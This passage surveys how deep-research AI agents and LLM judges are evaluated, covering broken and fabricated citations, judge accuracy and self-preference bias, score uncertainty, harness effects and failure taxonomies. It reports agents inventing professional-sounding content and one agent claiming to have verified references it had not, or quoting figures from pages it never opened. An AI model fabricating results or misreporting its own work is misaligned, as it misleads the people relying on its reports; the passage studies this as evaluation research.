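All these methods depend on opening the cited page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in reports that agents had written for DeepResearch Bench. They found that 18.5% of 11,309 links from Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent didn't work, compared with 10.1% of 4,121 links from OpenAI's.

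The researchers then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classified the address as fabricated if the archive had no copy. The fabrication rate was 13.3% for Gemini and 3.5% for OpenAI, whose dead links were mostly real pages that had since disappeared. The researchers describe these rates as lower bounds, but some of the "fabricated" addresses may well have been real, because the archive doesn't hold every page that ever existed.

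Wang and colleagues count dead links as errors, so an old report can lose points because a page disappeared after the agent read it. Changed pages are harder to notice because the link still works, but a figure on the page, such as an import duty, may be different. Saving a copy of each page when the agent reads it would let the grader check the claims against the same text.

Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors especially affect professional sources. In a second test, with expert questions from 32 fields, automated requests were blocked for between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's links, most of which led to academic publishers. Rao and colleagues left such links out of their failure counts after finding that 99.7% of a sample were live in a real browser. Onweller and colleagues counted them as failures, so a memo that cites a subscription market study could score lower than one that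 cites a free blog.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mainly because of blocks, paywalls and timeouts. It also doesn't check what the pages contain. Onweller and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's links always worked, but the sources supported fewer than half of its cited claims.

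### When support and truth differ

Citation checks handle calculated figures badly. If a memo cites a sales page and a price page for its revenue estimate of €12.5 million, LiveResearchBench can count two errors, because it requires each cited source to support the claim on its own. DEER classifies an author's own results as needing no citation, so it wouldn't check the figure. A better test would check each input against its source and then repeat the calculation, much as DeepWeb-Bench's grader checks derivations.

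A claim can be false even if its source supports it. DEER's "claim factuality" measures whether the cited pages support the claims, but those pages can be wrong or out of date. A page's age alone doesn't show whether it is out of date. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thomson*, a report on a model for legal, tax and news work, that some old legal precedents remain binding while later rulings have replaced others. A legal memo could therefore quote a replaced judgment accurately and still misstate the law.

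A claim can also be true but fail a citation check. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured citation recall in three open-source systems. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. When a sentence failed, they looked for its content in the material the agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 31% of the errors the main agent introduced into final reports were claims that its material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on notes that had none. Some of those claims may need only the right link, but a reader can't tell which from the report alone.

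## How reliable automatic judges and score differences are

Rubric scores and citation checks both depend on thousands of small decisions by an LLM judge about whether a report meets a requirement. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often such decisions are right. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, released that June, has 1,615 human-labelled decisions about deep-research reports and 843 about coding agents.

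### How often a judge is right about one criterion

The reports and criteria come from earlier benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II. Hired annotators and an internal group each marked every criterion as met or unmet without seeing the other group's marks. They agreed on 90.4% of the criteria across both kinds of task, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the text. They then gave 18 models the same decisions, one criterion at a time. These are the balanced accuracies of four of them on deep-research reports:

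| Kind of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 95.6 | 94.6 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Numbers | 93.8 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| Logic | 95.7 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 86.4 |
| Facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| **Overall** | 94.7 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 91.4 |

The two groups of people averaged 94.49, so the best judge did about as well. The comparison may slightly understate the judge's performance, because when both groups made the same mistake, it became the official answer and a judge that got the criterion right lost credit. But most judges were weaker on content than on presentation, and 16 of the 18 did worse on logic than on format.

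RuVerBench covers the easier part of grading. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that call for a subjective judgement, depend on missing outside information or combine several independent conditions. For example, they dropped "use the most up-to-date information" unless the task fixed a date or source. Only about 6% of the original criteria were too ambiguous or unverifiable to keep, but the source benchmarks had already favoured checkable requirements. The judge also receives only the question and the report, so it can correctly mark the cargo-bike memo as giving an import duty even if the figure is wrong.

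The judges' two common mistakes were accepting partial evidence and adding requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the first mistake with a report that had to stay within 2019–2023. It passed the report because the stated time frame fell within those years, even though the report used older evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 made the second mistake when it failed a report that described the right software filter but didn't call it a necessary safeguard. The errors of Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude overlapped by only 16% on average, which suggests that using different judges together could correct some of their individual errors.

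Asking the same judge again helps much less. If a judge gives the right verdict on a criterion with probability $p$, the majority of an odd number $v$ of votes is right with probability

$$M(v) = \sum_{i=(v+1)/2}^{v} \frac{v!}{i!\,(v-i)!}\; p^{i}\,(1-p)^{v-i}$$

If a judge has an 80% chance of being correct on each vote, taking the majority of three independent votes raises that chance to 90%. If the chance is only 30%, three votes lower it to 22% and nine votes lower it to 10%, because voting reinforces a mistake that the judge usually makes. On deep-research reports, each of the six models tested gained less than one point from nine votes, with most of the gain coming within three to five votes.

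Developers can also save money by giving the judge several criteria at once. On deep-research reports, batches of two to four criteria changed accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points, with no consistent pattern. The test used about 320 criteria, so chance could explain many of the smaller changes. On the much longer coding records, batches of four or five lowered every model's accuracy, often by more than 20 points.

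These accuracies may not apply to other benchmarks that use similar judges. Peng and colleagues ran most of their judges at high reasoning settings, but *DRACO* ran Gemini 3 Pro at the lowest setting and turned reasoning off for its two alternative judges.

### Keeping the criteria that judges agree on

In *FinResearchBench II* (July 2026), Luan, Sun and colleagues used judges to choose the criteria as well as apply them. The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark starts with 104 questions that people had asked a financial research service. Ten products answered each question, and language models read the reports and proposed 14,450 yes-or-no criteria.

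To check the automatic judges, three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each marked a sample of 4,052 cases, where a case is one criterion and one report. On average, a judge and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of the cases (kappa 0.694), while two analysts agreed on 81.1% (kappa 0.622).

If every case has one right answer and errors are independent, these figures are consistent with analysts being right 89% of the time and judges 94%. The analysts may also have disagreed because they hold different professional views, such as what counts as explaining a fall in profit. A judge that follows the wording closely could then agree with each analyst fairly often without having more financial expertise.

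The paper also reports 98.67% agreement between judges and analysts, but only for cases where all three judges agreed with one another and so did all three analysts. That excludes 29% of the sample. Over the whole sample, the majority of judges matched the majority of analysts 90.4% of the time.

Luan and colleagues then kept only the criteria on which all three judges agreed for all ten reports, which left 3,687, or 25.5%. In the sample, the judges were unanimous in 85% of cases, and at that rate they would agree on all ten reports for only about a fifth of criteria. The criteria that remain are therefore likely to be ones that leave little to interpret. For the cargo-bike memo, "states the import duty" would probably be kept, but "weighs the two sales counts sensibly" probably wouldn't.

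When one model graded the same reports three times, its verdicts also changed more often on criteria about insight (10.0%) than on those about following instructions (6.9%). High agreement on the final list of criteria is partly a result of how the team chose them, and is weak evidence of whether judges can grade insight. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their "gold" criteria are reproducible rather than proven correct. The list also can't include a point that all ten products missed, because the criteria came from those products' reports.

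A second filter removed criteria that every product met or every product failed, which left 2,600. The products' ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the best and worst grew from 25.6 points to 36.4. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on how many such criteria a benchmark keeps.

### Judging the argument

*ReportLogic* (2026) tests judges on a harder task, deciding which of two reports is more logically sound. A judge's answer counts as correct only if it picks the human-preferred report whichever one is shown first, so guessing separately each time would score 25%. Five general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google scored between 62% and 69% on deep-research reports. All their scores are multiples of 1/102, which suggests a test of 102 pairs, too few to show which judge was best. All five still scored well below the accuracy judges reach on single criteria.

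In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and a Qwen model judged literature reviews by people and AI systems. The model's scores for coverage had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts'. It did worse on whether the evidence supported the claims, and on structure and suggestions for research. The experts ranked the human reviews first overall, but the model gave people an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490. With a gap that large, GPT-5.2 would be expected to win practically every comparison. Other models may do better than this one uncalibrated judge, but a comparison between agents and professionals shouldn't rely on such a judge alone.

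Some validation studies make judges look better than independent grading would. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read the judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria and called 97.5% of the judgements reasonable. People may accept a plausible explanation for a score they would not have given themselves. The two groups in Peng and colleagues' study, who did not see a judge's answers, agreed with each other only 90.4% of the time.

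Small samples also make it hard to tell how reliable a judge is. *CompareDR* (2026), a comparison of commercial agents, checks its judge against human preferences on 80 pairs of reports. If a judge agreed with people on 80% of those pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate would run from about 71% to 89%.

### Judges that prefer familiar writing

An agent could also gain an unfair advantage if the judge comes from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of older open models. Every family judged answers from every pair of families, shown in both orders, for 9,312 decisions in total. No model judged its own answers, but each judged answers from another model in its family.

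A judge may favour answers from its own model family because they are better, so a test for bias has to compare different judges on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support. The other three judges also favoured them, with 54.4%, which leaves 7.6 points of extra support from the same-family judge. This extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and adjusting for human ratings of quality didn't reduce it.

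One likely reason is that models favour text they find easy to predict. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused it. Hiding the author's name doesn't remove familiar wording, and in a test of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding names removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers. A preference for predictable text could also explain some of the bias against people in *LitReview Arena*. In a blind test of short stories, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that LLM judges favoured AI-written text much more than human raters did.

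Detailed criteria help, but they don't solve the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks on which software could establish whether an answer met each criterion. They looked only at criteria an answer had failed, and calculated

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that a judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

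A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It was right on 97% of all verdicts, so the ratio compares small error rates. The mistakes in its own answers may also have been harder to spot. But when the researchers compared answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. These extra points were measured against the majority verdict of five models rather than the judgment of doctors. The Llama models showed no clear self-preference. On the automatically checkable tasks, using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The bias was stronger on criteria that describe faults, which often carry the heaviest penalties in a professional rubric.

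The scores that *DRACO*'s three judges gave the same systems show a similar pattern:

| System | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity, using Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 67.2 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with basic tools | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| Gemini's agent | 37.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
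| OpenAI's o3 agent | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with basic tools | 31.9 | 46.7 | 58.7 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini agent | 25.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |

The Claude judge scored the two plain Claude models 10 and 12 points higher than the Gemini judge did, and OpenAI's agents slightly lower. A preference for its own model family is a plausible explanation, but GPT-5.2 also scored the plain Claude models relatively higher than Gemini did, so Gemini may have scored them unusually low. GPT-5.2 did not obviously favour OpenAI's agents. Perplexity's researchers describe the order of the systems as stable across judges, which is true of the first four places. Lower down, OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with one judge and lost to it by 9.3 with another.

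### Length and order

The evidence on length is more reassuring. Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between word count and DEER's quality scores across 800 reports, or within most of its 50 tasks. This doesn't fully rule out a bias toward length, which could be hidden if the wordiest agents happened to write worse reports. RubricAtlas found higher scores for longer reports, but its scores measure how much of the required analysis each report contains, and longer reports have more room for it.

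The order in which two answers appear can strongly affect the verdicts of weaker judges. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Judges that guessed without regard to order would pick a different winner at most 50% of the time, so position partly determined these judges' choices. Running each comparison in both orders reveals the problem, but it turns many decisions into ties.

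Longer lists of reports are also hard to rank. Liu and colleagues gave judges reports of nearly equal length and no rubric. GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports 92% of the time but put three in the right order only 47% of the time. The researchers note that judges often assessed the wrong qualities or lacked the up-to-date knowledge they needed.

### How judge errors change a score

A judge's errors usually shift a score even when they seem balanced. Let $\pi$ be the true share of criteria that a report meets, $q_1$ the judge's accuracy on met criteria and $q_0$ its accuracy on unmet ones. The share that the judge marks as met is

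$$\hat{p} = \pi q_1 + (1-\pi)(1-q_0)$$

If a judge is right 95% of the time on both true passes and true failures, a true pass rate of 90% is measured as 86% (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05), and a true pass rate of 30% is measured as 32%. The gap between two systems is multiplied by $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the judge's accuracy on true passes and true failures. Here that factor is 0.9, so a 60-point gap shrinks to 54 points.

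*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to reverse the calculation:

$$\pi = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This turns the 86% back into 90%. In practice, researchers have to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample that people have also graded. A weak judge makes the denominator small, so slight errors in these estimates can change the corrected score a lot. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the simple correction produced 90% confidence intervals between 76 and 96 points wide on a 100-point scale. Better statistical methods made them about a third as wide.

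The correction also goes wrong if the judge's error rates differ between two systems. Suppose both systems meet 60% of their criteria, and the judge correctly passes 95% of the met criteria for each, but wrongly passes 5% of the unmet criteria for the first system and 15% for the second. The first system then scores 59% and the second 63%, although they are equally good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether the judge's accuracy differs between the systems being compared.

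Errors do much more damage when a report has to meet every criterion. If the errors are independent, a 95%-accurate judge passes a perfect report on all 40 criteria with probability

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

The judge would wrongly fail the other 87% of perfect reports. If it were 99% accurate, 67% would pass. In practice, the judge's errors may cluster in confusing reports, in which case more of the clear ones would pass. A client who wants a strict acceptance threshold could ask a person to check only the failed criteria, which at the lower accuracy would average two per perfect report.

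### How much a different set of tasks would change the score

*DRACO* reports scores with margins of about 0.3 points, such as 70.5 ± 0.3 for Perplexity's best version. The margins come from grading the same reports five times, so they don't measure how much the score would change if the benchmark had used another 100 tasks.

If an agent's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation $s$, the standard error of its average over $n$ tasks is $s/\sqrt{n}$. If $s$ is 20 points, the standard error is 2 points for 100 tasks and 4.4 for 21, so the 95% intervals are roughly ±4 and ±9 points. *DRACO* averages ten tasks per field, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points with the same $s$, so its rankings within individual fields are weak evidence.

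Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise because both attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If each system's scores have a spread of 20 points and the correlation between them is 0.6, the standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{20\sqrt{2(1-0.6)}}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 1.8$$

With the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6 with basic tools beat Gemini Deep Research by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Perplexity's newer version beat the older one by 3.3 points, which is borderline, and beat plain Opus 4.6 by 10.7 points, which is well beyond what the choice of tasks would explain.

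The agent can also produce a different report each time it runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up software, ran each task three times. An agent's result on one task typically varied by 7 to 13 points, but its score over the whole benchmark varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points depending on the agent. Hy4-Preview varied the most, scoring 34.6, 32.7 and 40.2.

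Some agents are much more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The model's average score was 90.8, with a standard deviation of 1.8 between runs. It fully completed 42 tasks in every run and six in none. If the 50 tasks were a random sample, these differences between tasks would give its completion rate a standard error of about 4.6 points, more than twice the variation between runs. Neither benchmark involves research reports, whose scores may vary more or less between runs.

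With $n$ tasks, $r$ research runs per task and $g$ gradings per report, the three kinds of variation combine as

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{nr} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{grade}}^2}{nrg}}$$

Suppose the spread in scores is 20 points between tasks, 10 between runs and 4 between gradings. The last figure is close to the 4.1 points that Wang and colleagues estimated for RubricAtlas. With 100 tasks, one run and one grading, the standard error is 2.27 points. Grading each report five times lowers it only to 2.24, and running the agent five times on each task lowers it to 2.06. Using 400 tasks, with one run and one grading each, lowers it to 1.14.

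Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two versions of an agent on a fixed set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study of 500 coding tasks in which detecting a 2-point improvement took about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement took about 36. In many cases, developers who announce a 1-point gain after a single run are probably reporting noise.

None of these intervals accounts for a judge's consistent errors. For RubricAtlas, Wang and colleagues had a second judge grade all 989 reports, and it scored them on average 8 points lower than the first judge had. But it reversed the order of only one of the 36 pairs of agents that the first judge had scored more than a point apart.

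### One model in two harnesses

Perplexity's harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on *DRACO* by 10.7 points, from 59.8 to 70.5. That gain is larger than the gap between Gemini's agent and OpenAI's o3 agent. The size of the gain also depends on the judge: it falls to 7.7 points when GPT-5.2 does the grading and to 5.4 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 does.

The older Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points from Perplexity's harness, about twice as much as Opus 4.6 did. Upgrading from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 added 13.1 points with basic tools but only 3.3 inside the harness. The newer model may need less help with planning or checking. Because the gain varies by model, evaluators can't estimate a harness's benefit once and add it to every model's score.

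Comparing models fairly requires running them all in the same harness. Chen and colleagues did this when they compared Thomson, their model for legal, tax and news work, with other models, using identical prompts, comparable reasoning settings and the same grading. On legal deep research, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.8, Kimi K3 89.8 and Thomson 88.9. The harness may not be neutral, though, because Chen and colleagues built it and also trained Thomson for deep research. They also can't rule out that companies add hidden instructions to models available only through the companies' own servers.

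A comparison of finished products is more useful to the cargo-bike company, because the company will buy the model and harness together. But the result is weak evidence of which model is better, and it can become outdated when the vendor changes the model or the harness.

### What a fair comparison should report

*DRACO* publishes a good deal of the information that a buyer would need, but its main results still leave important gaps:

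| Information | What *DRACO* gives |
|---|---|
| Model, tools and version | Named for each system, though the products' internal tools are unknown |
| The judge's accuracy against people | An internal study, with no error rates in the main text |
| Results with other judges | Scores from three judges |
| Variation between research runs | A note that the same two systems stayed on top, with no spread |
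| Uncertainty from the choice of tasks | No interval in the main results |
| Cost | Tokens and time, but no prices |

Evaluators should report the missing judge error rates separately for met and unmet criteria, and for each system. They should also state which kinds of variation their intervals include and compare systems using the score differences on each task, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends. Publishing the score for every task and run would let readers calculate these intervals themselves.

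Cost and running time can change which system is the better choice. Perplexity's version of Opus 4.6 averaged 245 seconds per report, compared with 193 for the plain model, and processed about 13% more input text, a modest increase for a gain of 5 to 11 points. OpenAI's o3 agent took about 30 minutes. A fair test should state the price of each report, including the cost of failed runs, and any limits on time or searches. If one agent costs five times as much as another, a buyer might also want to see what the cheaper one achieves with five attempts, plus the cost of choosing among those attempts.

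Very close scores are better reported as ties. Luan and colleagues do this for Doubao and Gemini, which finished 0.19 points apart, and present their results as tiers.

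## Measuring the stages of research separately

Even an accurate score measures only how good a report is. Developers also need to know why a report is weak, because a bad plan, a poor search, a faulty calculation and careless writing each need a different fix.

### How one wrong input reaches the recommendation

Suppose the agent writing the cargo-bike memo leaves the word "electric" out of its plan:

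| Stage | What the agent does | Sound, given what it had? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides to look up how many cargo bikes shops sold last year | No |
| Search | Finds the trade association's page | Yes |
| Reading | Copies the count of 40,000 | Yes |
| Calculation | Multiplies 40,000 by €5,000 and takes a tenth, which gives €20 million | Yes |
| Writing | Explains that €20 million exceeds the €15 million needed, and recommends entry | Yes |

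With the right count, the result is €12.5 million and the recommendation is the opposite. Four of the five stages worked, so a simple average of stage scores would give the memo 80% even though its recommendation is wrong.

The same memo could also have come from an agent that planned well but never found the statistics office's count, or from one that read both counts and picked the wrong one. A reader can't tell from the finished memo which of these happened. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) similarly argues that unsupported claims are hard to trace to planning or summarizing without a record of the whole investigation.

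*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* describes how Gemini's agent estimated the Chinese market for carbon contact strips, the replaceable parts through which metro trains draw power from overhead wires. The agent assumed six replacements a year, a figure from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. It had also found and cited a 2023 paper about strip wear on a Guangzhou metro line, but took no replacement rate from it. That paper was about abnormal wear, so it might not have supplied a better figure, and the agent may have needed to search further or give a range. The estimate is proportional to the replacement rate, so it is 50% too high if metro trains need only four replacements a year, and a supplier could build a factory based on it.

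### FINDER and its 14 types of failure

That case comes from FINDER, a set of 100 tasks adapted from DeepResearch Bench. Seven experts made the requests longer and more specific. For example, a one-line question about why people accept misinformation became a request for a 6,000-word paper with at least 30 peer-reviewed references. The experts also wrote checklists, which had 419 items left after a language model removed the unclear or irrelevant ones.

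The checklists grade only the report. To work out what went wrong earlier, the researchers developed a failure taxonomy called DEFT from about 1,000 reports:

1. Five language models from different companies read the agents' work and labelled its faults, starting from three example labels.
2. Software found labels with similar meanings and a language model merged them, which left 51.
3. People and models grouped these into 14 types over three rounds. In each round, three experts independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 records, then spent about five hours resolving their differences.
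4. The researchers sorted the 14 types into three stages. They then examined 36 records from two agents they had held back, and found no new types.

| Stage | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.1% | Shallow analysis (11.1%), misunderstood request (10.6%) |
| Retrieval | 33.1% | Too little outside information (16.3%), unverified sources (8.7%) |
| Generation | 38.8% | Fabricated but professional-sounding content (19.0%), wrong format or style (10.7%) |

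In one fabrication, Kimi K2 attributed an audited annual return of 30.2% to an investor's family fund, although such funds rarely publish their results.

The share for fabrication depends partly on the tasks. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that only searches the web cannot conduct. Another required data from research databases that Perplexity's agent couldn't open, but the agent still filled the 11 chapters it had planned. An honest agent would have admitted the problem, but requests like these probably lead to more fabrication than ordinary ones.

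The models that labelled the faults could also mistake recent facts for fabrications. In the paper's sample failure analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro labels events in July 2025 as made-up "future events", although the paper came out five months after that date. It also classes Obsidian Bases as nonexistent, although the note-taking app Obsidian released that feature the same year. The experts may have caught some of these mistakes, but they reviewed only samples.

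Assigning failures to stages is partly guesswork. DEFT classifies fabrication as a generation failure, but the researchers also found that it tends to occur alongside poor retrieval. A developer who saw that generation had the largest share of failures might try to improve the writing when the agent needed better sources.

FINDER converts the number of errors $E_i$ at stage $i$ into a score for $|D|$ tasks:

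$$S_i = |D|\cos\left(\frac{E_i}{|D|}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right)$$

The curve is lenient toward agents with few errors. With 100 tasks, 20 errors still give a score of 95, and 50 errors give 71. Reversing the formula recovers the error counts, which are easier to interpret:

| Agent | Reasoning errors | Retrieval errors | Generation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 29 | 15 | 29 |
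| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 47 | 74 | 71 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 66 | 59 | 80 |

Kimi K2 scored less than 3 points below Gemini on RACE but made three times as many generation errors. OpenAI's agent made nearly five times as many retrieval errors as Gemini's, yet its citations were more accurate (66% against 57%). Both results could be right, because DEFT's retrieval errors include failing to look for information or to use it.

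### Errors in the agents' logs

In their error analysis, written for a 2026 workshop on how AI agents fail, Yu and colleagues worked from full logs of what agents did. They ran two research systems whose logs they could read on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, and GPT-5 looked for three kinds of error. A report could have more than one:

| Result | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
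|---|---|---|
| No error found | 44 | 13 |
| Ignored contradictions or relied too heavily on some sources | 10 | 23 |
| Made claims without enough evidence | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| RACE score | 53.6 | 48.0 |

The RACE scores show which system wrote better reports on average, but they don't show that the two had almost opposite weaknesses. One needs the request repeated often, and the other needs to report when it lacks evidence. Some of the difference could come from self-preference, since GPT-5 was both the judge and the model in the first system.

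Both studies found that agents often invent content. DEFT's 19% is a share of all failures, whereas Yu and colleagues counted reports. Unsupported claims made up 29% of the errors they found for Open Deep Research and 73% for Step Deep Research. These shares would tend to be higher than DEFT's anyway, because Yu and colleagues used only three types of error, while DEFT has 14.

The FINDER study concluded that understanding the task was not the agents' main problem, but Open Deep Research drifted from the request in half of its reports. These findings may both be correct, because an agent can understand a request at the start and lose track of it after reading a hundred pages. DEFT also counts a wrong format or style as a generation failure, which makes problems with instructions look less common at the reasoning stage.

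Neither taxonomy has a separate type for calculation errors. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, an agent estimated how many jobs an airport with 500,000 passengers a year would support. It quoted two rates from other airports, 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat. For 500,000 seats, these rates give 5,700 and 2,500 jobs, but the agent answered 1,560. The judge classified this as neglect of contradictions. That label could lead a developer to work on how the agent compares sources, when the agent needed to check its arithmetic.

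### Scoring financial analysis in four steps

Zhu, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *FINDEEPRESEARCH*, do score calculation separately. Their benchmark requires reports on 64 listed companies from eight markets, in four languages. Its grading scheme, HisRubric, has 247 items per report, divided among four abilities:

| Ability | What the agent must do | Best score (out of 100) | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
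| Recognition | Find a stated fact, such as income before tax | 59.5 | Grok 4 DeepSearch |
| Calculation | Work out a figure, such as the volatility of the share price | 44.6 | Grok 4 DeepSearch |
| Abstraction | Summarise patterns in the data | 44.8 | OpenAI o3 Deep Research |
| Interpretation | Explain what the data imply | 20.3 | OpenAI o3 Deep Research |

Recognition and calculation items are worth one mark each, and abstraction and interpretation items are worth two. The total of 350 marks implies that there are 103 two-mark items, which together account for 59% of the marks. A language model grades the simpler items as right or wrong. It gives partial credit for most of the others, based either on how many of three to five key claims the report covers or on a 10-point marking scheme.

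OpenAI's agent scored 37.9 overall and Grok's scored 37.3, although they had different strengths. Seven of the 16 systems tested followed the required format perfectly, so correct formatting was little indication of the quality of a report's contents. These systems date from 2025, and newer ones may score considerably higher.

The calculation score still doesn't isolate calculation, because the agent has to find the inputs first. If wrong inputs never lead to the right result, then

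$$P(\text{result right}) = P(\text{inputs right}) \times P(\text{result right} \mid \text{inputs right})$$

Suppose an agent has a 59.5% chance of finding each figure, and a ratio needs two of them. If the chances are independent, it finds both 35% of the time, which would limit its calculation score to 35 even with perfect arithmetic. Agents often find figures from the same financial statement together, so the limit is probably higher, but missing inputs could still explain much of the low calculation score. In one example, OpenAI's agent gave a company's volatility as 20.1% instead of 17.4%. Zhu and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to the difficulty of obtaining a year of share prices. A cleaner test would give the agent the correct prices and score only the calculation.

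The interpretation score is probably somewhat too low. Language models drafted the reference answers, financial experts checked them, and a language model then wrote the marking schemes from those answers. An analyst who reached a different but well-supported view could therefore lose marks. HisRubric also barely tests planning, since every agent receives the same outline of six sections and 18 subsections.

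### Grading the process and the report

*MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) grades the logs and reports of 13 systems. It has 100 tasks, 30 of them with attachments such as images, PDFs or spreadsheets. One judge scores the quality of the report, and an agent checks the report's factual claims against the web and any attachments. The outcome score is the average of the two results.

For the process score, GPT-5.2 divides the log into steps and rates the research on breadth, depth, refinement, critical thinking and efficiency. It also compares the log with the report to check whether the report includes the main findings, whether the report's conclusions trace back to the log, and how the agent handled contradictions. Each part makes up half of the score.

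Across the 13 systems, the process and outcome scores had a correlation of 0.88. The MiroMind team concludes that a good process reliably predicts a good outcome. That is plausible, but there are reasons to expect the true relationship to be weaker:

- Half of the process score depends on the report, so the two scores partly measure the same thing. Using only the five ratings of the research, the published results for text-only tasks give a correlation of about 0.78.
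- The four leading systems have a large influence, and three of them are versions of MiroMind's own agent. Among the other nine, the correlation between process and outcome is about 0.61.

Systems with the same process score can write reports that differ in quality and factual accuracy. Kimi K2.5 and Manus both scored 64.2 for process on text-only tasks. Kimi's reports scored higher than Manus's for quality (75.7 against 55.4) but lower for factual accuracy (65.4 against 72.6).

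MiroMind's agent also came first overall, but the benchmark drew 65 of its tasks from patterns in MiroMind's internal testing. Five experts ranked ten systems on five of the tasks and chose the same top three as the benchmark, in the same order, which is some reassurance. The six systems tested with a Gemini model in place of the original judge also stayed in the same overall order, but their process scores rose by 17 to 21 points, so a process score means little by itself.

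The comparison between logs and reports may be more useful than the overall process score. The best system scored 87.0 for including its findings in the report but only 63.3 for conclusions that traced back to its log. OpenAI's agent scored 83.6 and 59.0 on the same measures. The agents may have made up the untraceable conclusions, or reached them through reasoning missing from their logs.

### Hidden work and unexpected routes

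*MiroEval* can't grade the process of a commercial agent that hides its intermediate steps. An agent with a sparse log may also lose marks for traceability even if it did the research. Comparisons between products therefore partly measure how much each company discloses.

Without a log, evaluators can try to infer what went wrong from the report. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) looks for gaps in the research by examining which criteria a report meets and misses. If the cargo-bike memo misses every criterion about regulation, the agent probably never researched the rules. But a memo that misses only the criterion on electric-bike sales could have come from any of the three histories described earlier.

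An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. In one FINDER task, an agent claimed to have verified all its references, but several links didn't work and other references were reviews or commentaries that the user had asked it to exclude. The agent in Yu and colleagues' airport case gave precise figures from reports it had never managed to open. A harness can record every search and every page opened, which is much better evidence than the model's own plan or summary, but the record can't show whether the model used a page properly.

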